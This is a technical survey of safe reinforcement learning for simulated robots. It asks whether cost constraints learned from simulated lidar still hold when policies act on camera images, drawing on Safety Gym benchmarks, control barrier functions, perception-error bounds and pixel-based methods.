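# Does learned constraint satisfaction survive changes in what the agent perceives?

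## What it means to learn a constraint from one kind of observation

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the designer attaches to unsafe events such as hitting a person, and requires the agent to keep its total cost under a limit. In the usual benchmarks, a simulator gives the agent exact distances to the things it should avoid. A robot in a warehouse or on a street has no such simulator and often has to work from cameras. So it matters whether an agent that learned to satisfy a constraint from exact distances still satisfies it when it acts on images, and whether it still does so when the scene looks different from those in training.

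A small robot on a flat floor can turn and drive forwards or backwards. A green circle marks its goal, which moves each time the robot reaches it. Eight blue circles, each 0.3 metres in radius, are hazard zones. The robot can drive through them, but each time step it spends inside one adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each has a new random layout.

This is the Goal task of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced the suite as a proposed standard benchmark for the field, and OpenAI released it with *Safety Gym* (2019). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes their later rebuilt and extended version, whose *Goal* page is the source for the count of eight hazards. The robot can steer by camera or by simulated lidar, a short list of distances that the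 simulator computes. Adding "Vision" to a task's name switches the robot from lidar to the camera, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision* page.

### The constraint in training

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward r and a cost c at each step, and a cost limit d. A policy, written π, chooses the actions. Training looks for the policy that solves

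maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where the sums run over the steps of an episode and E is the average over episodes. Ji and colleagues set d at 25. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a much faster benchmark of the same kind, use the same figure. For the small robot, a limit of 25 allows 25 of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. "Satisfying the constraint" is therefore a weaker achievement than never entering a hazard, and because the limit applies to an average, a policy can pass with a few terrible episodes among many clean ones.

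A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can read the right penalty off the safety requirement before training. If it is too small the agent learns to accept hazards, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing at all. Lagrangian training gets round this by adjusting the penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier λ, as it goes. With R(π) for the expected total reward and C(π) for the expected total cost, it solves

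max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and averages the cost. If the average exceeds d, it raises λ, and the next update gives up more reward to avoid each unit of cost. If the average is below d, it lowers λ, but never below zero. Ji and colleagues start λ at 0.001, so at first the robot explores with almost no penalty for hazards. They found the method sensitive to how fast λ changes, because large steps make it swing back and forth and small ones slow training.

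None of this guarantees that a policy will keep its cost under the limit, even with perfect lidar. On the Goal task with eight hazards, Ji and colleagues measured an average cost of 48.2 for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. Adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO reduced the cost to 37.6, still well over the limit of 25, and lost more than half of the reward. TRPO, a different algorithm, reached 22.9 with the same kind of multiplier and kept about 72% of plain PPO's reward. Measuring how much safety a camera loses therefore requires comparing its cost with figures like these rather than with zero.

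A policy can also satisfy a constraint while failing at its task. In Ji and colleagues' tests on a harder level of the Goal task with a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier had a cost of exactly zero but a reward of 0.06, against 42.04 for plain PPO. It met the constraint by hardly going anywhere. A camera-based policy might likewise lose nearly all its task success and be perfectly safe, or reach every goal by driving over hazards, so a fall in task success does not measure a fall in safety.

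### Where the constraint ends up

After training, the designer keeps the policy and discards the multiplier, the limit and the cost function. For the small robot, Ji and colleagues' policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It takes in 48 lidar values and 12 readings from the robot's own motion sensors, and outputs a forward force and a turning speed. A trained network may turn the robot away when the hazard readings ahead are high, but the weights that produce the turn also steer the robot to its goal. The network has no separate rule, such as "stay 0.3 metres from the centre of a hazard", that an engineer could remove and connect to a camera.

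The cost function depends on the true state s, the positions of the robot and the hazards, while the policy receives only an observation o = O(s). Swapping lidar for a camera changes O but not the cost c(s, a) or the limit d. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a learned cost function will transfer well between tasks, since a rule against striking humans applies whatever the robot is building. This seems plausible, but it concerns cost functions and changes of task, so it does not show that a policy will still satisfy the constraint when its inputs change.

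### What simulated lidar takes care of

The default lidar in Safety Gym, "pseudo-lidar", casts no rays, although its name suggests a laser scanner. The code in *engine.py*, the source file that builds the environments, computes the readings from the exact object positions stored in the simulator. It divides the full circle around the robot into equal bins, calculates the direction and distance of each hazard, and sets each bin according to the nearest hazard in it, or to 0 if there is none. It repeats this for the goal and for vases, which are fragile blocks. The 16 bins for each of the three types give the 48 values, out to a range of 3 metres.

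(The formula on Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, distance divided by maximum range, is probably a slip, since an object touching the robot would then read the same as an empty bin. The page's other option, e^(−αD) for an object at distance D, rises as the object gets closer.)

Giving each type of object its own channel removes much of the difficulty. A number's position in the vector determines which type of object it refers to, so the policy never has to tell a hazard from a vase. A vase in front of a hazard does not hide it, lighting and colour have no effect, and the bins cover the space behind the robot as well as in front. Both suites also offer a "natural" lidar that does cast rays through the simulated scene, but the Safety Gym code checks them against one group of objects at a time, so a vase still cannot block the view of a hazard. Even so, tasks become significantly harder with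 this lidar, according to the *Objects* page, and Ji and colleagues found that the original version missed low-lying objects.

The justification for lidar observations on the same page is that they are local, and so closer to what real robots get. They are local, but they are also labelled by type and free of obstruction. This makes them privileged information, meaning exact facts that a simulator can supply in training but nobody can supply at deployment. A real scanner sweeping above the floor would miss a circle painted on it.

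The camera in Safety Gym gives the robot a colour image of 60 by 40 pixels, or 7,200 numbers. A hazard appears as a thin, translucent blue disc seen at a slant, and it may be partly hidden behind a vase or out of the frame. The policy now has to infer what the disc is and how far away it is.

### Safety filters, which keep the rule separate

Some systems hold the constraint in a separate component, such as a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety filter as a monitor that judges whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for overriding the proposed action when the monitor flags it. Any policy can propose the actions, including one that has learned nothing about hazards.

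Many filters use a control barrier function, or CBF. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h of the state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. For a single hazard, h could be the robot's distance from the centre minus 0.3. The function qualifies as a CBF if in every state at least one available action u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

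Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the hazard, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. If α(h) is simply h per second, a robot one metre from the edge may approach at up to one metre per second, and a robot ten centimetres away at a tenth of that. (This works for a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly. One that commands forces needs an h that takes account of speed.) Given a proposed action u₀, the filter then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality:

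minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

An action that already satisfies the inequality goes through unchanged. Wang and colleagues contrast this with filters that do nothing until the system reaches the boundary and then switch to the fallback, which interferes less in principle but can make the motion jerky. Ames and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, a controller obeying the inequality never takes the system out of the safe set and steers it back if noise pushes it out. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost.

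The proof is about the state x, though, so an agent that receives an image must first have x estimated from it. *SEO* (2023), a paper on energy use in driving controllers, describes a steering filter that works on the distance and angle to an obstacle, which perception models estimate from sensor data. If the estimate puts the obstacle half a metre too far away, the filter enforces its inequality for the wrong position. The rule stays the same when the sensor changes, but its safety now depends on whatever supplies x.

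### Three ways from lidar to camera

A network built to take 60 distances as input cannot accept an image made of 7,200 numbers. Cropping the image to 60 numbers would not help, because the network was trained on distances and would receive pixel brightness instead.

One remedy is to estimate the old inputs. A detector finds the hazards in the image, a program turns their positions into a lidar vector or a state x, and the old policy or filter runs as before. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) is an early step in this direction that used object detection to enforce formal constraints on policies with visual inputs. This approach leaves the constraint unchanged, and an engineer can check the estimated distances against true ones. However, a policy trained on exact numbers has not been trained to handle wrong ones.

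The designer can instead train the policy again from images. The simulator still computes the cost from exact positions, so Lagrangian training works as described above and only the policy's input changes. CRAX supports this comparison by offering the same tasks with a state vector, an egocentric view from a camera on the agent, or an allocentric view from a camera outside it, with both views at 64 by 64 pixels. It can also give the policy pixels while giving the critic, which predicts future reward and cost during training, the exact state. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe policies from pixels "remains largely unsolved".

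Distillation uses the lidar policy as a teacher. The simulator produces lidar and camera observations at the same moment, so the designer can pair each camera image with the action the teacher chose from lidar, and train a student network to reproduce that action from the image alone. The student does not need a cost signal. It learns any caution present in the teacher's actions, along with the teacher's mistakes. A safety filter can also be the teacher, in which case the student learns the filter's corrections.

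If a policy trained from scratch on images hits hazards, the constraint was hard to learn from images with that method. This result is not evidence about transfer, because the policy had no previously learned constraint to carry over. If a distilled student hits hazards that its teacher avoided, the constraint failed to transfer, though a policy trained another way might still have learned it from the same images.

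### Missing information and appearance shift

Two difficulties affect all of these methods. One is that the new observation may lack something the constraint depends on. Suppose the robot is reversing and a hazard lies just behind it. The lidar vector registers the hazard, but a forward-facing camera produces the same image whether or not the hazard is there, even though the robot should act differently in the two cases. No detector can recover the hazard from that image, and neither a retrained policy nor a student can react to it. Memory of earlier frames or a second camera may help. The designer could also forbid reversing, which would probably make the robot reach fewer goals but no less safe.

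Appearance shift is the reverse case, in which one state produces different images. Painting the hazards grey or dimming the lights changes the image but not the cost or the positions of the robot and hazards. The image may still contain everything the robot needs, but a detector that learned to find blue discs can miss grey ones, and a policy or student that learned to steer round blue may drive straight across them. More varied training images can help with this, but not with a hazard outside the frame. Simulated lidar is unaffected because it doesn't measure colour. Safety Gym's camera images barely test for the problem, because the code changes the layout every episode but gives each type of object one fixed colour, so a camera policy can do well there by avoiding anything blue.

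## Estimating the old inputs from images: how perception error becomes constraint violation

Suppose an engineer keeps the small robot's lidar policy but estimates its lidar inputs from camera images. At each time step, a detector estimates the direction and distance of each object in the latest image, a short program sorts these estimates into the lidar bins, and the policy uses the binned values to choose an action.

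Suppose the edge of a hazard is 20 centimetres ahead, but the detector estimates 35. The policy acts as it would at 35 centimetres, which may mean it keeps going. The robot moves from its true position, and if it enters the hazard, it incurs the cost. The action comes from π(a | s̃), where s̃ is the estimated state, while the next state and the cost depend on the true state s. The robot is closer to the hazard when the next image arrives, and the new estimate often has much the same error.

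In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) worked out how much cost such errors can add to a policy that satisfies its constraint when its inputs are exact. They put the errors directly into the state vector and used no images, so their analysis applies to the lidar policy with any detector whose error can be bounded.

### Why the best policy has no slack

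Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it collects more reward than the optimal policy, which is the best one that keeps its expected cost within the limit d. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because the optimal policy collects the most reward of any policy that satisfies it. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. The Goal task almost certainly does, because driving through hazards is quicker than going round them. If a problem had no tempting policies, the designer could train for reward alone.

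They then prove that in a tempting problem the optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly d, the limit. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the limit is 25, the optimal policy has a cost of 15 and a reward of 20, and a tempting policy has a cost of 45 and a reward of 26. An agent could choose between the two at random before each episode, following the tempting policy one time in three. Its expected cost would be ⅔ × 15 + ⅓ × 45 = 25, which is within the limit, and its expected reward would be 22. This is more than 20, so the first policy cannot have been optimal. A mixture that improves on a policy in this way exists whenever the policy's expected cost is below d.

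An ordinary policy chooses each action from the current state alone, so it cannot store the result of a coin toss. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the lemma for an augmented class of policies, with an extra indicator that is set at the start of the episode and records which behaviour to follow. They remark that most environments do not need the indicator, because the costs of ordinary policies vary continuously and some ordinary policy will have a cost of exactly d. This shows that such a policy exists, but doesn't quite show that the best policy is one of them. The lemma also concerns an average over episodes, and in the example a third of the episodes have an average cost of 45.

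A policy whose expected cost is exactly at the limit has no slack, so any perception error that raises the expected cost breaks the constraint. A designer can create slack by training with a stricter limit than the real one, but this lowers the reward. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning from vision, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed close to whatever limit the experimenters set, and tighter limits gave lower rewards. Trained networks are not optimal policies and can end up on either side of the limit.

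### How much cost an error can add

Liu and colleagues' bounds depend mainly on the size of the error and the smoothness of the policy. Let ε be the largest possible error in the state, so that ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε. Let L, the policy's Lipschitz constant, limit how fast its action probabilities change as the state changes:

D(π(· | s̃), π(· | s)) ≤ L‖s̃ − s‖

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no actions in common. So the product Lε is, in effect, the greatest chance that an error changes the robot's action on a given step.

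The bounds use discounted cost, E[Σ γᵗcₜ], in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later costs count for less. If C is the largest cost of a single step, the total can never exceed C/(1−γ). Finally, p is the highest probability, over all available actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. If the observation is wrong once, in one state, and exact from then on, the expected cost rises by at most

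2Lε(pC + γC/(1−γ))

Inside the brackets, pC covers the next step, and γC/(1−γ) covers every later step on the assumption that the robot pays the maximum cost at each of them. If the observations are wrong throughout an episode, the expected cost is at most

d + 2LεC · (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) · (pₘₐₓ + γ/(1−γ))

where pₘₐₓ is the largest p in any state. The term with (1−γ)² allows for the fact that errors take the robot into states it would otherwise have seldom visited.

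With L = 0.5, ε = 0.05, C = 1, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 everywhere, Lε is 0.025, so an error changes the action at most 2.5% of the time. One wrong observation adds at most 0.05 × (0.1 + 9), or about 0.46. Errors throughout the episode can add up to 0.05 × (10 + 9) × 9.1, or about 8.6. The total cannot exceed 10 in any case, so this second bound rules out very little.

Over longer horizons the bound rules out nothing. A discount of 0.9 gives weight to roughly the next ten steps, but Liu and colleagues used 0.995 in their experiments, which gives weight to about 200 steps. With the other numbers unchanged, the episode bound then allows an extra cost of about 41,600, when the maximum possible is 200. Lε would have to be about twenty times smaller for the bound to fall below 200. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added cost vanishes as ε or L goes to zero. That is true, but it does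 not make the bound close to the real cost at any other value.

The bound is loose partly because it counts a robot that enters a hazard as violating the constraint forever, when the robot usually drives out again. Better algebra would help only to a limited extent. With a 2.5% chance of a different action at every step, the chance of 200 steps without one is below 1%, and the smoothness of the policy does not limit how bad the violations get after that.

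The bounds are more useful as a guide to what helps. The added cost shrinks if perception is more accurate, if the policy is smoother, or if the robot keeps further from danger and so has a smaller p. (A policy that ignores its inputs has L = 0 and is immune to perception errors, but it can't steer.)

For a camera, ε is hard to bound. On a lidar channel that falls from 1 at contact to 0 at 3 metres, an error of 0.05 is 15 centimetres, and a detector might be that accurate. But if the detector misses a hazard directly ahead, the reading drops from nearly 1 to 0, an error far larger than any small ε. The errors of vision-based estimators also vary with the state, so a single ε has to cover the worst state. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) models the errors this way. An ε measured in one set of scenes may not hold once the lighting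 changes.

### Why the task score can hide the failure

Tempting policies earn more reward than the optimal policy, so an error that makes the robot behave more like them raises both reward and cost. In the Run tasks that Liu and colleagues used, a robot earns reward for moving fast along a track and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit or leaving the track. If its speed reading is too low, the robot may speed up, which earns more reward and breaks the limit.

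Small errors chosen to raise the cost increased a simulated car's reward in this task from 561 to 625, and its cost from 0.16 to 184, in an episode of 200 steps. Anyone watching only the car's progress would have seen an improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that progress is usually easy to monitor, but a safety measure may show nothing until the robot hits something.

Reward can also fall without a constraint violation. Errors chosen to make the car's reward as low as possible reduced it by about 12% and left the cost at zero. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. There, cost-raising errors nearly halved the car's reward and increased its cost from 1.3 to 39. The reward can therefore rise or fall when the agent violates the constraint.

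### Costs under worst-case errors

Liu and colleagues used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier to train policies with a cost limit of 5. They then tested the policies with exact observations, with random observation errors, and with observation errors of the same maximum size chosen to raise the cost.

| Task | Cost, exact observations | Cost, random errors | Cost, worst-case errors | Cost, worst-case errors after robust training | Reward given up by robust training |
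|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 0.0 | 10% |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 3.0 | 24% |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 2.2 | 12% |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 0.9 | 56% |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 1.9 | 35% |

With exact observations, every policy was within its limit and four had plenty of slack, so the boundary lemma can't fully explain the later violations. The perception errors added far more constraint cost than the slack could absorb. The maximum error was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged ant.

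In robust training, the policy receives wrong observations while it collects experience, and the multiplier responds to the resulting cost. Liu and colleagues increased the size of the errors gradually, because large errors at the start can keep a policy from exploring. The method brought the worst-case cost under 5 in all six tasks, but the policies lost 10% to 56% of the reward they earned with exact observations.

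In theory, a policy that stays within its limit under the errors of a given size that raise its cost the most will stay within it under any errors of that size. But the experimenters could only approximate those errors, using a learned estimate of future cost. When they chose errors to raise the reward instead, the robustly trained drone in the Run task had a cost of 13.5. Evidently, errors of the same size could raise its cost more than the ones it had trained on.

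Remedies that need less computation did worse. When the policy was penalised for responding differently to slightly different observations, which should make L small, the car's worst-case cost in the Circle task was 126, against 39 without the penalty. Training with random errors reduced the car's cost under random errors in the Run task from 16.7 to 1.0, but its worst-case cost was still 184.

Protection against noise in the robot's actions doesn't carry over to errors in its observations either. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied entropy regularisation, a training bonus for keeping actions varied. They found that, in constrained problems, the bonus favours behaviour that leaves many safe actions open later, which protects against action noise. Liu and colleagues had tried the same kind of bonus against observation errors and found no benefit.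 In the car's Run task, the largest bonus gave a worst-case cost of 168 and the smallest gave 42. Having many safe actions available probably helps little if the robot's observation doesn't show the danger.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, retested Liu and colleagues' robust training on four tasks with errors that can grow from one step to the next. Such errors are closer to those a camera produces, since a detector that misjudges a distance in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next. In the two tasks with a ball-shaped robot, the method's cost rose from 8.6 and 4.6 under the kind of error used in training to 25.3 and 29.3 under growing errors. In the two tasks with a car, it stayed below 3 under both kinds. Xu, Yao and colleagues' own method, which trains the policy to keep an estimate of its worst-case cost under the limit, had costs of 3.8 and 1.6 in the ball tasks under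 growing errors. However, the older method had the lower cost in all four tasks under the original kind of error. Robust training seems to protect mainly against the errors that the designer included in training.

### Costs under ordinary errors

Worst-case figures overstate the effect of a working camera's errors, because those errors are not selected to cause harm. Random errors are a fairer test, and in the table above they still push four of the six policies over their limit.

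In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on the Goal task itself, with the small robot and with a car. They trained policies with a cost limit of 25, then froze them, added random noise to each reading at 5% of its range, and ran 10,000 episodes per setting. They counted an episode as over budget only if its cost exceeded 100, four times the training limit.

| Robot and training method | Over budget, no noise | Over budget, 5% noise | Task failed, no noise | Task failed, 5% noise |
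|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot, PPO | 10.6% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Small robot, PPO with multiplier | 2.0% | 17.5% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Small robot, TRPO with multiplier | 2.1% | 11.2% | 0.8% | 31.0% |
| Car, PPO | 19.5% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Car, PPO with multiplier | 3.7% | 18.5% | 10.1% | 83.1% |
| Car, TRPO with multiplier | 3.0% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 69.2% |

Noise made every constrained policy both less safe and less successful. For the car, it eliminated the benefit of constrained training with PPO. The constrained policy went over budget about a fifth as often as the unconstrained one without noise, but more often than the unconstrained one with noise. The small robot's constrained policies kept some of their advantage. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per method and robot, so another training run might give a different ranking, but the deterioration is too large and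 consistent to be due to chance.

The average cost would have hidden much of this. For the small robot trained by TRPO with a multiplier, 5% noise cut the average reward from 21.7 to 2.3 but raised the average cost only from 29.3 to 31.8, and the cost was over the training limit of 25 even without noise. When GS and colleagues drew the noise from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, the average cost fell to 26.1, which on its own would suggest a safer policy, but the share of episodes over budget rose from 2.1% to 8.2%.

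Their headline measure has a different drawback. It counts an episode as a failure if the robot either fails its task or goes over budget. By this measure, the small robot trained by PPO with a multiplier failed 57% of episodes under 5% noise, but most of those episodes failed the task without going over budget. In a speed-limit task, an ant trained the same way went over budget in 80% of episodes without noise. With 5% noise it never went over budget, because it could hardly walk, and its task failures rose from 2% to 63%.

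Noise in the actions did much less damage. At 10% of the action range, it left the small robot's failure rates almost unchanged. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in results from the benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), where noise in a simulated running robot's observations reduced its reward more than noise in its actions did.

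GS and colleagues added this noise to the whole input rather than getting it from a camera, so it presumably also reached empty lidar bins, where a detector would usually report nothing. A real detector would also make more persistent errors and sometimes miss a hazard completely. The 17.5% is therefore evidence that the lidar policy is fragile, but a poor prediction of how often a robot with a camera would go over budget.

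To make such a prediction, an engineer can record the detector's errors over many images, including how they vary with position and how long they last, then replay them to the lidar policy in simulation and measure the constraint cost. The same records can help set a safety margin at run time, as in *VISION-SLS* (2026), where the controller plans for every vision error up to an assumed size.

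## Learning the constraint from pixels instead of lidar

A designer can also train a new policy directly on camera images, without a detector, while the simulator computes the cost as before. This is retraining rather than transfer, because the new policy starts from random weights instead of the lidar policy's weights.

Transfer results are hard to interpret without retraining results for comparison. Suppose a student learns to imitate the lidar policy from images and ends up with an average cost of 60 against a limit of 25. If a policy trained directly on the same images stays under 25 and earns a similar reward, the images contained enough information to satisfy the constraint, and the student failed because of how it was trained. If direct training also fails, the cause is unclear. The problem could be the imitation, the camera, or a network that reads small images badly, and another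 method might still succeed on the same images.

### The same tasks with three kinds of input

Tomilin and colleagues ran this comparison on CRAX with four algorithms: plain PPO; PPO with a Lagrange multiplier; P3O, which keeps increasing a penalty on cost while the policy breaks the constraint; and FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy and holds its expected cost to the limit. Each algorithm learned separately from a vector of lidar, compass and motion readings, an egocentric camera, and an allocentric camera, with the usual cost limit of 25. They trained each combination ten times, for 500 million steps per run, on the easiest of CRAX's three levels.

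On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images. In these tasks, a jointed arm has to reach a target, or a legged robot has to move forward under a restriction on its speed, height or footing. Plain PPO, which had no constraint to learn, also failed, so these failures reflect the difficulty of controlling a body from images and are not evidence about safety. The image policies received one frame at a time, which may partly explain the failures, because a single frame can't show how fast a leg is swinging, whereas the vector observations include joint velocities.

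The other three tasks use a small rolling robot. They are Goal, here with twelve hazard zones; Circle; and Push, in which the robot pushes a block to the target. The policies did learn from images in these tasks, but every algorithm earned less reward from the egocentric camera than from the vector, and even less from the allocentric camera. The constrained algorithms gave up reward and still did not reliably stay within the limit, particularly with the allocentric camera. Results also varied more from one training run to the next.

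Tomilin and colleagues plot the image results without tabulating them, but they do tabulate the vector results that the image policies had to match:

| Algorithm | Goal, reward | Goal, cost | Push, reward | Push, cost | Circle, reward | Circle, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | 64.5 | 227.7 | 127.0 | 45.0 |
| PPO with multiplier | 34.3 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 17.6 | 89.9 | 25.3 |
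| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | 47.7 | 26.7 | 96.7 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 64.3 | 24.4 | 88.7 | 32.5 |

With vector input, the constraint barely reduces reward in Goal, where FOCOPS earned as much reward as plain PPO with a quarter of the constraint cost. In Circle, all three constrained algorithms exceeded the limit even with exact distances, so image input can't fully explain why an image policy exceeds it there.

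Plain PPO helps separate the two difficulties because it has no constraint, so the reward it loses between vector and image observations is due to vision alone. It lost reward in all three tasks, which suggests that a constrained policy's drop in reward is also partly due to learning from images. But the constrained algorithms also had trouble meeting the cost limit, even though they receive the true cost throughout training and can always reduce it by moving less.

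The allocentric camera's poor results are surprising. In Goal, it follows the robot from above at an angle, so it can show hazards behind the robot that a forward-facing camera would miss. Perhaps it was hard to locate the robot in the image and each hazard's position relative to it, with only a few pixels for each object. The experiment does not test this explanation.

Some of the shortfall may also come from the training settings. PPO has a setting that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In a separate test with vector input, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO with a multiplier in Push from 25.3 to 81.2, with the cost still at about 25. The image policies trained at 0.3, and how much the lower value would have helped them is unknown. Their critics also worked from images, although CRAX lets a designer give the critic the exact state. CRAX therefore shows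 that standard algorithms do worse when a designer replaces the vector with a camera and changes little else, but not that the constraint is unlearnable from pixels.

An agent may well be able to learn the constraint from pixels. In HASARD, PPO with a multiplier kept close to its limit when the policy saw only images of first-person 3D scenes built on a version of the video game *Doom*. But that result doesn't show how much reward the policy lost by relying on images. Measuring that would require running the same task with exact distances.

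### Remembering what the camera saw

Methods designed for images usually compress the recent history of images and actions into a latent state, a short list of numbers that stands in for the true state. The policy acts on this latent state rather than on the latest image alone.

Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, built a method of this kind called Safe SLAC. One network infers the latent state z from the previous latent state, the last action and the new image. Another predicts the next latent state before the new image arrives. Training minimises

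−log p(image | z) − log p(reward | z) − log p(cost | z) + KL(inferred z ‖ predicted z)

The first three terms are small when z is enough to reconstruct the image, the reward and the cost. The last term measures how far the inferred latent state differs from the predicted one, so reducing it makes the networks learn how the scene changes over time. Hogewind and colleagues added the cost term to an existing method that ignored safety. Without this term, a network could reconstruct most of an image correctly while leaving out a thin blue disc that covers a few pixels.

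Two critics then work from z. The reward critic estimates future reward, and the safety critic, Q_c(z, a), estimates the future cost of taking action a. The safety critic learns from its own later estimates: after each step, training moves Q_c(z, a) towards the cost just charged plus γ times the estimate for the next latent state and action. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high value of

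Q_r(z, a) − λ · Q_c(z, a)

along with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Hogewind and colleagues first tried to adjust λ using the safety critic's estimates, but these were biased enough to prevent the policy from becoming safe. They used the actual cost of each training episode instead. So even a method that predicts cost from images relied on the simulator's exact cost to decide how cautious the policy should be.

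Safe SLAC ended under the usual cost limit of 25 in nearly all of the six Safety Gym tasks it was tested on. The exception was a four-legged robot, which earned a very high reward and went slightly over. Making λ adjust three times as fast reduced both its cost and its reward. With that robot excluded, Safe SLAC did better on average than older algorithms that used the robots' sensors, including lidar, instead of a camera. This comparison changes both the algorithm and the input, so it shows that a better learning method can more than make up for a harder input, but not that a camera is as good as lidar.

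In the Push task, Safe SLAC was safe but earned little reward, while the older algorithms, which used sensor readings, earned much more. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to the camera view, because the box hides the surroundings while the robot pushes it. A later result on the same task makes this explanation less certain.

### Planning with a learned model

The agent in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) learns a world model that predicts the next latent state, reward and cost from the current latent state and a proposed action. It can then try out actions in the model before taking any in the simulator.

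At each decision, one version of the agent samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs them through the model. It adds up the predicted cost of each sequence and scales the total to the length of a full episode. With 1,000 steps in an episode and a limit of 2, a sequence passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.03, which rules out almost any visit to a hazard. If enough sequences pass, the agent keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward; otherwise, it keeps the ones with the lowest predicted cost. It samples new sequences close to those it kept and repeats the process six times. Then it carries out the first action of the result and plans again from the next image.

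Planning each action takes time, so another version plans only during training. It trains a policy on sequences generated by the world model, with a multiplier on the predicted cost. The policy then acts without planning.

On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera input, Huang and colleagues brought the cost close to zero. The version of their method that plans during training earned a similar reward to LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less cost. In Goal and Push with the small robot, their agents also matched the reward of DreamerV3, a world-model agent with no constraint. In these two tasks at least, an agent can learn from images to satisfy a much stricter constraint than the usual cost limit of 25 and lose almost no reward.

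The success in Push casts doubt on Hogewind and colleagues' explanation for their failure, but doesn't refute it. Huang and colleagues gave their agents a rear camera as well as a front one, so either the second camera or the better method could explain the success.

Huang and colleagues also ran two Goal tasks on vector input, one with the small robot and one with a car, and costs were again close to zero. The conditions were nearly the same, except that the cost limit was 2 with images and 0 with vectors. They explain that a learned cost model can predict a tiny positive cost even in a completely safe state. With a limit of zero, every plan might then fail the check, and the agent would become too cautious to learn. With vector input, they avoided this problem by calculating the cost from the predicted observations instead of using a cost model.

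The constraint reduced reward more in FormulaOne, a racing task where a car has to follow a track without touching barriers or fences. On Level 1, with image input, the constrained agent earned a reward of 25.3 with a cost of 0.43, while DreamerV3 earned 32.2 with a cost of 56.4. The constrained agent's reward was therefore about a fifth lower.

### Predicting whether a violation is coming

The cost signal itself can be hard to learn from, whatever the input. Most steps cost nothing, and the expected future cost can jump when the robot's path changes slightly. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained the latent state to predict a quantity that changes more gently. Their feasibility score is the largest discounted cost that lies ahead:

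F(s, a) = E[max over t of γᵗcₜ]

An ordinary critic estimates the sum of the discounted costs instead of the largest one. Suppose the robot will reach a hazard in five steps and spend ten steps crossing it, with γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 for each step inside. The sum is about 9.1 now, rises to 9.6 when the robot reaches the edge, and then falls to 1 by the last step of the crossing. The feasibility score is 0.95 now, rises to 1 at the edge and stays there until the robot leaves. Cen and colleagues prove that, along any path, the score changes no more from step to step, on average, than the sum does. If each step costs either 0 or 1, the score also approaches the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint as γ approaches 1.

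The policy still trains against the usual limit on total cost. The score only shapes the latent state, which has to contain enough information to predict the score. Cen and colleagues also train the latent state to predict later latent states, so that it reflects how the scene changes.

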